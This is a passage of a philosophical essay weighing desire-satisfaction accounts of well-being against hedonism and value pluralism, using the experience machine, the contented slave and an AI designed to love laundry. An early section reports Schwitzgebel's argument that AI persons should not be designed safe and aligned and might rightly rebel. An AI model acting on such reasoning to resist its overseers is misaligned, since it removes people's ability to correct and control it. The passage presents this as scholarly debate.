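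Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object to this sort of design in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). One of their examples is a conscious space probe designed to want to dive into the Sun for science. They argue that if we make an artificial mind that deserves as much moral consideration as a human being, we should design it to appreciate its own worth and leave it free to explore values other than ours. A probe that respected itself might still choose to dive, but it would be able to take its own life seriously when making that choice.

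In *Against Willing Servitude* (2025), Adam Bales argues that designing artificial minds with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Petersen's comparison with evolution is a natural reply, but evolution didn't select our desires for an owner's convenience. Parents do shape their children's desires, sometimes for selfish reasons, and people criticise them when this leaves a child unable to want anything else.

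Schwitzgebel goes further in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (2025). Engineers usually try to make AI systems safe, so that they don't act against human interests, and aligned, so that their goals match ours. Schwitzgebel argues that we should not design persons this way, because a person with proper self-respect would be ready to reject our values, and even to rebel if we oppressed them badly enough. If artificial persons are possible, this creates a serious conflict, since rebellious ones could be very dangerous. We could avoid the conflict by not building artificial persons. A desire account can also recommend this if many people want to be safe, but its reason would then have nothing to do with the servants.

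A desire theorist can also recommend caution for the servants' sake. Engineers might fail to remove every desire that conflicts with serving, and a being trained to say it was content would say so even if they had failed, much as enslaved people told their owners what the owners wanted to hear. So we would have good reason to let the launderer stop work and try other things. If it went straight back to the laundry every time, a desire theorist would have to conclude that the engineers had not wronged it. Schwitzgebel, Garza and Bales could still object, because they think self-respect and autonomy matter even for a being that doesn't want them.

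## Does it matter if happiness is not the only thing of value?

A being that loves doing laundry, and always has some to do, is presumably happy. People who find its life troubling often say that happiness is not the only thing of value, and they say the same about contented slaves. This is a direct objection to hedonism. At first it doesn't seem to apply to desire accounts, because people also want to know the truth, to achieve things and to see their children do well, and a desire account counts these wants whether or not satisfying them makes anyone happier. The objection therefore looks like a reason to count desires instead of pleasures.

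The objection can still damage a desire account if getting what you want is a kind of happiness, or if freedom and the other valuable things matter even to someone who doesn't want them.

### Nozick's machine

The standard argument against hedonism uses Robert Nozick's experience machine, which he introduced in 1974 and described again in 1989. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes the later version, in which friendly beings from another galaxy offer everyone a machine that can supply any experience, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. You can program the rest of your life in advance, and once inside you forget that you chose it, so everything seems real. You needn't stay out to help other people, because they can plug in too. Most people say they would refuse, and philosophers usually base the argument on this refusal.

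1. Most people would refuse to plug in, although the machine would give them more pleasure than ordinary life.
2. The best explanation is that they care about living in contact with reality for its own sake.
3. The best explanation of why so many people care about it for its own sake is that it really is good for them. Hedonism is therefore false.

The third step is not conclusive, since most people could be wrong about what is good for them. But a desire theorist needs only the first two. If people want contact with reality, the machine thwarts that desire without their noticing, and on a desire theory that is enough to make the machine bad for them.

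### What people choose

Experimenters have mostly challenged the second step. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) suggested that people refuse the machine because they don't want to leave the life they have. He told students that they were already inside such a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove this status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for keeping things as they are. In his scenario, readers advise a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Boris had nearly all his best experiences in the machine, and he must now choose between the two permanently. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, used the same scenario but made the two lives equally happy. In a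 later survey, reported in *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) told some people that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own.

| Choice | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Plug in or stay out, in Nozick's 1974 version | 79 students | 84% |
| Leave the machine, knowing nothing about life outside | 24 students | 54% |
| Leave the machine for a maximum security prison | 24 students | 13% |
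| Leave the machine for life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| Boris, with more pleasure in the machine | about 80 students | 45% |
| Boris, with equal happiness either way | 81 people online | 90% |
| Plug in or stay out, in a revised version | 140 people online | 58% |
| The same, after family and friends have plugged in | 101 people online | 32% |

De Brigard concluded that it is wrong to treat people's refusal of the machine as evidence that they value reality. That seems too strong. With only 24 students in each group, the 54% could easily have been 35% or 70%. As Rowland points out, the machine is the status quo in the reversed case, so the bias favours staying, yet about half the students still chose to leave. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes only the 13% from the prison version. When The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the study, its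 writer sided with the 87% who would rather stay in the machine than wake up in prison, but people can make that choice and still value reality.

Weijers's result for Boris is more impressive, but it is unclear how much of it is due to status quo bias. Giving Boris his half-and-half history raised support for the machine from 48% to 60% in an earlier run, but seems to have made almost no difference in the main experiment. Much of the shift came from tidying up Nozick's story and asking people to choose for somebody else. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine had ignored his instructions, for example by worrying that it might break down.

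People who choose the machine for Boris may also value reality, but less than a large gain in pleasure. Rowland tested this by making the pleasure equal in both lives, and 73 of 81 people chose reality. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Encyclopedia objects that the survey didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference.

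The Encyclopedia's other objection is stronger. In this version, Boris loses nothing by living in reality, so even someone almost certain that only pleasure matters would choose reality in case it matters too. Rowland's survey therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much.

The 2018 survey helps to show what people value about reality. Support for staying out of the machine fell from 58% to 32% if their families had plugged in. If only pleasure mattered, this would make no difference, because the machine would supply enhanced versions of their families anyway. Some people may have been thinking of their duties to their families, although the survey told them not to. But many probably wanted the company of the actual people they loved, and cared less about reality without them.

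Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found something similar when they replaced the machine with pills. In their experiments, 29% of participants said they would use the machine, and 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences without altering how they perceived the world. When the pill improved their abilities instead, 89% would take it.

Together these studies weaken the argument that reality must be good for everyone because nearly everyone insists on it. They weaken desire accounts much less. Even if De Brigard is right that people refuse the machine only because they want to keep the life they have, plugging in would still thwart that desire. Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that subjective theories of rational preference cannot plausibly condemn status quo bias as irrational. A theorist who counts only idealised desires would have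 to ask whether people would still have this desire if they were fully informed, but one who counts actual desires can include it.

### A pill for the joy of discovery

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) argues that people value several things directly. Yudkowsky, an American writer, recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and that taking them would be more fun than doing science. Yudkowsky answered that he would make sure never to take them.

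He accepts that people tend to do what makes them happy, but that doesn't make happiness their only reason. You might take a painkiller both to relieve a headache and to finish what you are writing. To reduce all value to happiness, you would have to show that happiness is the *only* thing that matters, which is much harder than showing that it is involved in every decision, or even that it matters most.

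Yudkowsky does not take the opposite view, that things matter apart from anyone's experience. He would place no value on a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody saw them. In his view, a discovery has its full value only if somebody really discovers something and enjoys it. The pill supplies only the enjoyment. He lists art, science, love, freedom and friendship among the things he values and says that none of them reduces to anything else.

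A desire theorist can accept nearly all of this. If Yudkowsky wants to make real discoveries and enjoy them, the pill satisfies only part of his desire. The essay describes what he wants, and he may well be typical, but it gives the theorist no reason to think discoveries would matter to someone who didn't care about them.

### Should you learn to want the machine?

In *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (2017), Dan Lowe and Joseph Stenberg argue that if the experience machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is a serious problem for desire theories too.

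Some people want to plug into the experience machine, and a desire theory implies that it could be very good for them, particularly if they care only about how their lives feel. Anyone who thinks that life in the machine is bad for a person, whatever that person wants, must therefore reject desire theories as well as hedonism. A desire theorist can reasonably reply that our own reluctance to plug in misleads us when we judge people with different tastes. But hedonists can similarly reply that this reluctance misleads us about whether plugging in would be good for us.

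Lowe and Stenberg also ask whether people who don't want to plug in should acquire the desire to. Suppose Marta wants a real career and real friends, and would have a balance of +300 in ordinary life. A pill would make her care only about her experiences, and the machine could then satisfy new desires with a total strength of 1,000. Taking the pill and plugging in would thwart her current desires, which have a total strength of, say, 200. The balance would be 1,000 − 200 = +800, more than the +300 from ordinary life, so a theory that counts every satisfied desire as a gain implies that she should take the pill. This seems no better than telling a hedonist to plug in.

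If we follow Brian Barry's answer to Rawls and count only the desires that will exist whatever Marta does, we leave out the 1,000, and she has no reason to take the pill. But that rule also made it hard to explain why it can be good for someone to find a new interest. A desire theorist who wants to say that Marta should refuse the pill but take up the violin needs some way to distinguish the two, and may be tempted to say that music is worth caring about and the machine isn't.

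### Are the two theories really one?

Heathwood (2006), a defender of desire theories, raises a different challenge. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, he argues that the best versions of the two theories are the same theory.

Parfit wanted a stranger he had met to recover, but he seemed no better off when this happened without his knowing. Heathwood therefore first counts a desire as satisfied only if the person believes they are getting what they want. He then drops the requirement that the belief be true. On this version, what is good for you is wanting something for its own sake and believing at the same time that you have it.

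Then he turns to pleasure. If pleasure were one particular sensation, hedonism would imply that someone who wanted peace and quiet instead, and got it, was not very well off. Heathwood therefore treats pleasure as an attitude, that of being pleased that something is so. He defines this attitude through desire:

*A person is pleased that something is so if and only if they want it for its own sake and believe, at that moment, that it is so.*

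On both theories, the value of a life is the total strength of the desires the person believes are satisfied, minus the total strength of those they believe are thwarted.

Some apparent counterexamples depend on timing. Heathwood once wanted a sugary cereal he had loved as a child, and hated it when he got it. But he stopped wanting it at the first mouthful, so he never wanted it while believing that he was eating it. When his wife unexpectedly massaged his shoulders, he enjoyed it without having wanted it beforehand, but he wanted it as soon as it began. He also wanted to floss and knew that he was flossing, but he took no pleasure in it because he wanted it only for the sake of his teeth.

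These replies are good, but one can still reject the definition. A severely depressed father might want his son to be happily married, for its own sake, and know that he is, yet feel no pleasure. Heathwood would have to say that the father is pleased without feeling it, or that he doesn't really want his son to be happily married. Heathwood argues for the definition on the grounds that being pleased about something requires believing it, so pleasure can't be a basic attitude. But that shows at most that belief is part of pleasure, and the other part could be something like enjoyment instead of desire.

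Many desire theorists will object to an earlier step, which requires only that people believe they have got what they want, not that they actually have. If Mary dies believing that you will get her novel published, then on this theory you do her no harm by throwing the manuscript away. The theory also implies that life in the experience machine can be as good for a person as the life it imitates. Heathwood accepts this, and suggests that we rate deceived lives poorly because they lack dignity or achievement, not because they go badly for the person. He adds that anyone who disagrees can revise both hedonism and the desire theory so that pleasures, or satisfied desires, count for more when they are about something real. The two theories would still coincide, but the result would be far from what most people mean by hedonism, since how a life feels would no longer determine how well it goes.

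If Heathwood's unrevised theory is right, anyone who argues that happiness isn't everything is also arguing against desire theories. So anyone who adopted a desire theory because of cases like Mary's has a strong reason to keep the requirement that people really get what they want.

### Why Singer moved to happiness

Singer gave up preference utilitarianism. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), he and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defended hedonistic utilitarianism, which judges consequences by happiness instead of preferences.

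The main reason was that Singer's view of what morality is had changed. Partly under Parfit's influence, he came to doubt Hare's argument from the meaning of moral words. He now thought, as Henry Sidgwick had, that we can grasp some moral truths through reason, and that these truths don't depend on what anyone wants. This gave him much less reason to treat preferences as the measure of value. We can ask whether what someone wants is worth wanting, and people often want things because they already think them good.

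Someone who reasons this way could conclude that knowledge and freedom are good in themselves. Singer and de Lazari-Radek followed Sidgwick in holding that only desirable states of consciousness are good in themselves. Rowland lists them among the philosophers who think that biases distort our judgements about Nozick's machine. They also compared two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in a machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued that we prefer the real life because it helps other people, which makes it morally better but not better for the person living it.

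That is plausible when the real life includes important scientific discoveries, as in one well-known version. It explains less about Boris, since Rowland asked people what was best for him and told them to ignore the effects on others. Singer's new view also leaves him with Hart's problem about replacing people.

### The happy slave

A slaveholder could make a slave happy in several ways, and the theories disagree about which of them leave the slave worse off. The slaveholder could drug the slave's food to keep him cheerful, although the slave still wants to be free. He could falsely tell the slave that he is an employee who may resign at any time and that his wages go to his family. Guards would stop the slave if he tried to leave, but he likes the work and never tries. Or the slaveholder could train the slave to want to serve. The table assumes that the slave is as happy in each case as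 he would be if he were free.

| What is good for the man | Cheerful on the drug, but wants to be free | Wrongly believes that he is free | Wants to serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | no harm | no harm | no harm |
| Getting what he wants | harm | harm | no harm |
| Believing that he is getting what he wants | harm | no harm | no harm |
| Freedom, whether or not he wants it | harm | harm | harm |

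A hedonistic utilitarian like Singer can still use Hare's defence to condemn the slaveholder in all three cases, because slavery usually causes misery in practice. But if the enslaved man is as happy as he would be free, and nobody else suffers, the hedonist can find nothing wrong with his enslavement.

A desire account does better than hedonism in the first two cases. The man on the drug knows that he is not free and minds it, however cheerful he feels. The deceived man doesn't mind his situation, but he wants to be free to leave and wants his family to have his wages, and the slaveholder thwarts both desires. Both men are clearly wronged, and a desire account can explain why without claiming that freedom is good for people who don't want it. Heathwood's 2006 theory loses this advantage in the case of the deceived man.

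When the man wants to serve, he has no thwarted desire for freedom. Yudkowsky would still object, since he writes that an "external puppet master" can affect how he values an outcome, even if the people in it never know that anyone is manipulating them. But a desire account can count Yudkowsky's objection only as an onlooker's wish about someone else's life. Dworkin would exclude that wish as an external preference. If we include it, the desires of enough people who like having willing servants could outweigh it.

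## Are some acts wrong whatever anyone wants?

Critics who think a contented slave is wronged usually say that freedom matters in its own right, alongside happiness, fairness and other things. This is a form of value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values, none reducible to another. Whether pluralism threatens a desire account depends on what makes those values matter.

A desire theorist can accept a list of values as long as Yudkowsky's, or longer, provided that each counts only as much as people want it. But they must reject the kind of pluralism on which freedom counts just as much when people want it less, or don't want it at all. Singer had already moved toward this kind of pluralism when he added a value that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

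### Importance without desire

Sen and Williams suggest that desire might be necessary for something to matter, even if it doesn't measure how much that thing matters. But freedom would then still be worthless to anyone who stopped wanting it. Their stronger objection to measuring importance by desire is that a thing can be valuable even if nobody wants it. For example, they suggest that it may be important for a person to get a fair deal even if he has no particular desire for one.

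They also object to treating ideals as ordinary preferences, as Hare did when he gave the Nazi's ideal weight only in proportion to its strength. The same method would weigh an abolitionist's ideal by its strength, yet he would think slavery just as wrong if he cared about it less. When he says that slavery is wrong, he isn't reporting a strong wish and asking people to add it to the total.

In more ordinary claims for help, too, the strength of a desire can differ from its importance. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, describes a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. It doesn't follow that his claim to other people's help with the monument is as strong as his claim to their help in getting enough to eat would be.

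Suppose the builder wants the monument with strength 9, his neighbour wants food with strength 7, and we can help only one of them. Adding up these desires favours the monument, but most people would feed the neighbour. A desire theorist can reply that hunger also thwarts the neighbour's desires to work, stay well and play with his children. That is usually true, but the builder has desires like these too, and he is ready to sacrifice them all. If the neighbour's desires for food and health are only as strong as the builder's own, adding them up still favours the monument.

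Scanlon thought that we judge such claims by objective standards, meaning standards that don't rest solely on people's preferences. He admitted that the reasons for doing so seemed inconclusive and possibly circular. They would be circular if we said that food is more urgent than monuments because people owe each other food, and then said that people owe each other food because it is more urgent.

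Scanlon (1996) argues in a later lecture, *The Status of Well-Being*, that the measures of well-being we use in moral arguments are generally already moral ideas. Rawls's list of primary goods, such as income and liberties, covers only what social institutions are responsible for providing, so two people could have equal shares even if one were much happier and more successful. If Scanlon is right, the neighbour's claim is stronger because of what people can expect of each other, which needn't match how much each person wants help. But desire theorists hoped to derive what people can expect of each other from what they want.

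### Things people ought to want

Charles Taylor, in an essay for Sen and Williams's collection, argues that some goods differ from others in kind. Nobody can criticise you for failing to pursue wealth if you don't care about being rich. But if you sincerely don't care about integrity, people will think there is something wrong with you, rather than that integrity doesn't apply to you. Taylor imagines a man who helps starving refugees and tends his flowers, in each case only as much as he feels like at the time. We object that he ought to care more about helping the refugees, not just that his desire to help is weak.

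Fyfe could say that we condemn the man because we have reason to want people to care about refugees. This explains the condemnation well enough, but makes it depend on what the rest of us want. Taylor claims that caring about refugees is a higher goal than gardening, and he distinguishes a higher goal from one that people merely want more.

One of Taylor's examples is liberation, the ideal that human dignity consists in directing one's own life. People who hold this ideal often say that the powerful teach those they dominate to think little of themselves. In their view, a slave's contentment may be part of what slavery has done to him. He adds that citizens of a republic value self-government partly because they think it a higher form of life than living under even an enlightened despot. They could therefore object to Hare's Juba, however well its benevolent elite runs the plantations.

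### A nap in someone else's bed

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), gives an example of a wrong that seems to harm nobody. He imagines letting himself into your home while you are out, without damaging the lock, and taking a nap in your bed. He brings a hairnet and lint-free pyjamas and leaves everything clean, and you never find out.

A hedonist has trouble explaining what is wrong with this, but a desire theorist can easily answer that most people want strangers to stay out of their beds, and that an act can thwart a desire even if the person who has it doesn't know. We can test whether the wrong depends on that desire by varying what the bed's owner wants. Suppose the visitor wants the nap with strength 3, and an owner who minds wants him to stay out with strength 8.

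| The owner | Balance if he takes the nap | Did she agree? |
|---|---|---|
| minds, and he never asked her | 3 − 8 = −5 | no |
| wouldn't care, but he never asked her | +3 | no |
| minds, but reluctantly says yes | 3 − 8 = −5 | yes |

Most people would say that he wrongs the owner who minds and never agreed, but not the one who reluctantly says yes. He also seems to wrong the owner who wouldn't care, since it was up to her whether to let him in, though this wrong is less serious. These judgements depend on whether the owner gave permission, not on what she wanted. Ripstein would explain them by what he calls the sovereignty principle, on which each person has a sphere where they answer only to themselves.

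A desire theorist could reply that people want control over their homes, as well as wanting to keep strangers out. That would cover many owners who don't mind naps but would like to be asked. It wouldn't cover an owner who also doesn't care about being asked. The theorist might then say that she wants it to be *wrong* for people to enter without asking. Similarly, David Owens argued in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012) that we have an interest in certain acts being wrong unless we consent to them.

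Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, objects that this explains very little. Suppose someone says that you wrong a man on another continent by singing a nursery rhyme, because he has an interest in your not singing. She hasn't explained anything until she shows how your singing could make his life worse. Healey thinks Owens likewise needs to show how people's lives go better because certain harmless acts count as wrong. Appealing to a *desire* that such acts be wrong would be no more helpful, since we would still want to know why satisfying that desire matters so much.

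Healey is sympathetic to the idea that control matters to people for its own sake, but doubts that we need to find a damaged interest in every case to believe that harmless wrongs are wrong. Interests may instead determine the rules, and the rules determine which acts are wrong. People can reasonably reject a rule that lets strangers use their beds, because they have an interest in privacy. They can then expect strangers to stay out, and a stranger who breaks in wrongs them even if he sets back none of their interests that day.

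This resembles Hare's defence of firm everyday principles. But Hare's archangel would not object to a particular nap if it knew that the nap would thwart nobody's desires. On the view Healey describes, the nap still wrongs the owner. A desire theorist could adopt that view and say that people's desires determine which rules are justified. They would then have to give up the claim that each wrong act is wrong because of the desires it thwarts.

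Discrimination raises the same difficulty. Suppose a landlord throws away every application from a Black family without reading it. One applicant has already found a better flat and never learns what happened. She presumably wanted a fair hearing, so the landlord thwarted a desire. Another applicant has lived with prejudice for so long that he expects nothing else and has no wish to be treated as an equal, but the landlord wrongs him too. If the landlord instead rents to a Black family, he thwarts the desire of a tenant who badly wants the building to stay white, but he does not wrong that tenant.

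Most people seem to want fair treatment because they think unfair treatment is an insult. If so, their desire is a response to the wrong, so it can't be what makes unfair treatment wrong.

### Robbed of freedom

Quobna Ottobah Cugoano was 13 when kidnappers seized him as he played in the woods in what is now Ghana, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ottobah Cugoano*. He was enslaved on a sugar plantation in Grenada and gained his freedom after reaching England in 1772. In *Thoughts and Sentiments on the Evil of Slavery* (1787), he often describes slavery as robbery, in which slaveholders steal people's natural liberty and planters who buy slaves knowingly buy stolen goods.

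Cugoano had a practical reason for calling slavery theft. His readers already believed that theft was wrong, so he only had to persuade them that slavery was a form of it. This argument also gave him an answer to those who wanted to compensate planters for their losses, since the law required people who knowingly held stolen property to give it back.

Theft doesn't depend on how much the victim minds. If a trustee empties a bank account its owner has forgotten, he robs her even though she never misses the money. Similarly, someone who holds a contented man as a slave without his consent still takes something that belongs to him. It is less clear whether Cugoano thought people literally own themselves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, you can deny that anyone else owns you without claiming to be your own property.

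Olsthoorn (2024), in *After Abolition*, argues that Cugoano's explanation has two halves, robbery and dehumanisation. Slaveholders dehumanised people by buying and selling them, by valuing Black people's lives less, and by using them like machines or beasts of burden. Cugoano wrote of being "treated as a dog, and sold like a beast". He also wrote that giving a slave just enough to stay alive is no reward, because the slaveholder does it for his own benefit. A planter might therefore feed his slaves well, as he would a valuable horse, and still deny them human status.

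But this doesn't condemn every kind of servitude. Cugoano said the slaves some people kept in his own country were "well fed, and good care taken of them, and treated well". He also thought enslavement could be a just punishment for grave crimes. He wanted freed people to keep working for their former owners after abolition until they had served seven years in total, without torture or oppression. Olsthoorn concludes that, for Cugoano, neither a lack of freedom nor exploitation was enough by itself to make slavery unjust.

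### At the mercy of a kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit offers a different explanation, which fits the case of a kind master better. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that you are unfree if someone has the power to interfere in your choices as he pleases, even if he never uses that power. Pettit calls this domination. A slave with a kind master may do whatever he likes, but only as long as his master remains kind.

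Isaiah Berlin noticed that if being free meant only having no thwarted desires, a prisoner could free himself by ceasing to want to leave. Pettit adds that a slave can't free himself by charming his master either. In both cases, someone else still has power over him. On Pettit's account, training a slave to be content therefore does not make him freer, because it changes what he wants but not his master's power.

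Hare points out that masters tend to abuse their power, which is a good reason not to give anyone such power. But if we stipulate that this master will never abuse it and that the slave never worries about it, Hare's reason no longer applies, while Pettit's still does.

The two explanations also differ about the being that engineers designed to love laundry. It is hard to say that the engineers took away its freedom, since it had none before they made it, unless it gained a right to freedom as soon as it existed. But its owners clearly dominate it if they can reprogram it or switch it off whenever they like.

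Pettit's account needs limits, because parents have great power over young children without wronging them. Pettit can say that parents' power is not arbitrary if the law makes them use it for the child's good. A desire theorist might answer that the laws of Juba could likewise make owners use their power for their slaves' good. But Hare defines slaves as having no right of appeal against their owners, which makes this answer harder to defend.

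### What pluralists still have to explain

If freedom matters whatever anyone wants, pluralists need to say how much it matters compared with other things. The Camaicans would rather be slaves than go hungry. A pluralist who thinks they are mistaken must explain why and decide whether anyone may stop them. One who thinks they are right must explain how much food outweighs a person's freedom.

The pro-slavery writer James Tobin claimed that enslaved people in the West Indies were better off than the poor in Britain. Cugoano answered that this was false, and that if it were true, it would only show that the British poor urgently needed help too. His reply helps a little here, since we can likewise say that the Camaicans urgently need help, but it leaves open what they should do if none comes.

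Some pluralists admit that they have no formula for weighing different considerations. Taylor recognises at least three kinds of moral consideration: people's happiness, equal respect for everyone, and higher goals such as liberation. He thinks we have to rank them to live a single life, but that nobody will ever settle the ranking permanently. Scanlon also doubts that there is a general theory of how much weight to give enjoyment compared with success in one's aims.

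A desire theorist may see this as a serious weakness, but desire accounts have a similar one, as the case of Nadia and Owen showed. If preference utilitarians can reply that most real cases are too lopsided for this to matter, so can pluralists. We can know that cheap sugar wasn't worth enslaving people without knowing exactly how to weigh one against the other. The desire theorist does have one advantage, since we can at least ask the Camaicans what they want most.

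It is also hard to see why anyone should be moved by a value that nobody cares about. Scanlon, who rejects desire theories, concedes part of this point. He says that something seems to affect how well a person's life goes only if it affects her experience or what she achieves through her aims. Suppose a woman has a diseased organ that never troubles her, and she dies in an accident before anyone discovers the disease. Her health was worse than she thought, but Scanlon doubts that this made her life worse. By the same reasoning, it is hard to say how freedom would benefit a slave who has never missed it and has no aims it would serve.

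But a pluralist can say that the slave is wronged even if his life goes no worse for him, like the woman who never learns of the nap and wouldn't have minded it. This seems the best reply, although it implies that slaveholders don't harm such a man.

### Which comes first?

This dispute reflects an old question about whether we want things because they are good, or they are good because we want them. Desire theorists give the second answer. Sen and Williams think that a similar view, on which a thing is valuable because someone would choose it, gets the order backwards. "Whatever is most valuable" is a sensible answer to someone asking what to choose, but "whatever you would choose" doesn't help someone asking what is most valuable.

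Scanlon makes a similar point about learning French. If you fully understood how speaking it would improve your life, you might strongly want to learn. But your reason to learn would be the enjoyment and other benefits of speaking French, not the desire that thinking about them would produce. He says the same about a campaign to save Venice, where the reasons for saving the city don't depend on whether he wants to save it.

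This accurately describes how people think when they decide what to do, but it doesn't settle the matter, because desire theorists can accept it. The parents in Fyfe's example are thinking about their child's health, not about satisfying a desire. It could still be true that the child's health matters only because somebody wants it.

The answer may also vary from case to case. When two flavours of ice cream are equally nutritious, it seems odd to say that you like one more because you detect that it was better all along. In *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, Chang defends a hybrid view on which desires themselves can sometimes provide reasons. Scanlon also thinks people's attitudes matter. Nobody can pursue everything worthwhile, so it makes a difference which aims you adopt, and your life goes better if you achieve them. But the aim has to be worth having, and being easy to achieve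 is not usually a good reason to adopt it. His view therefore doesn't imply that someone could improve her life by becoming addicted to Parfit's drug.

Denying someone freedom, unlike denying him ice cream, seems wrong even if he doesn't want it. Suppose that, after many contented years, a slave begins to want his freedom and to resent how his master has treated him. He won't think that his master began to wrong him on the day he started to mind. A desire theorist can try to agree with him by counting his new desire that his earlier life had been different. But then the earlier treatment was wrong only because he later came to resent it, and it would not have been wrong if he had died contented.
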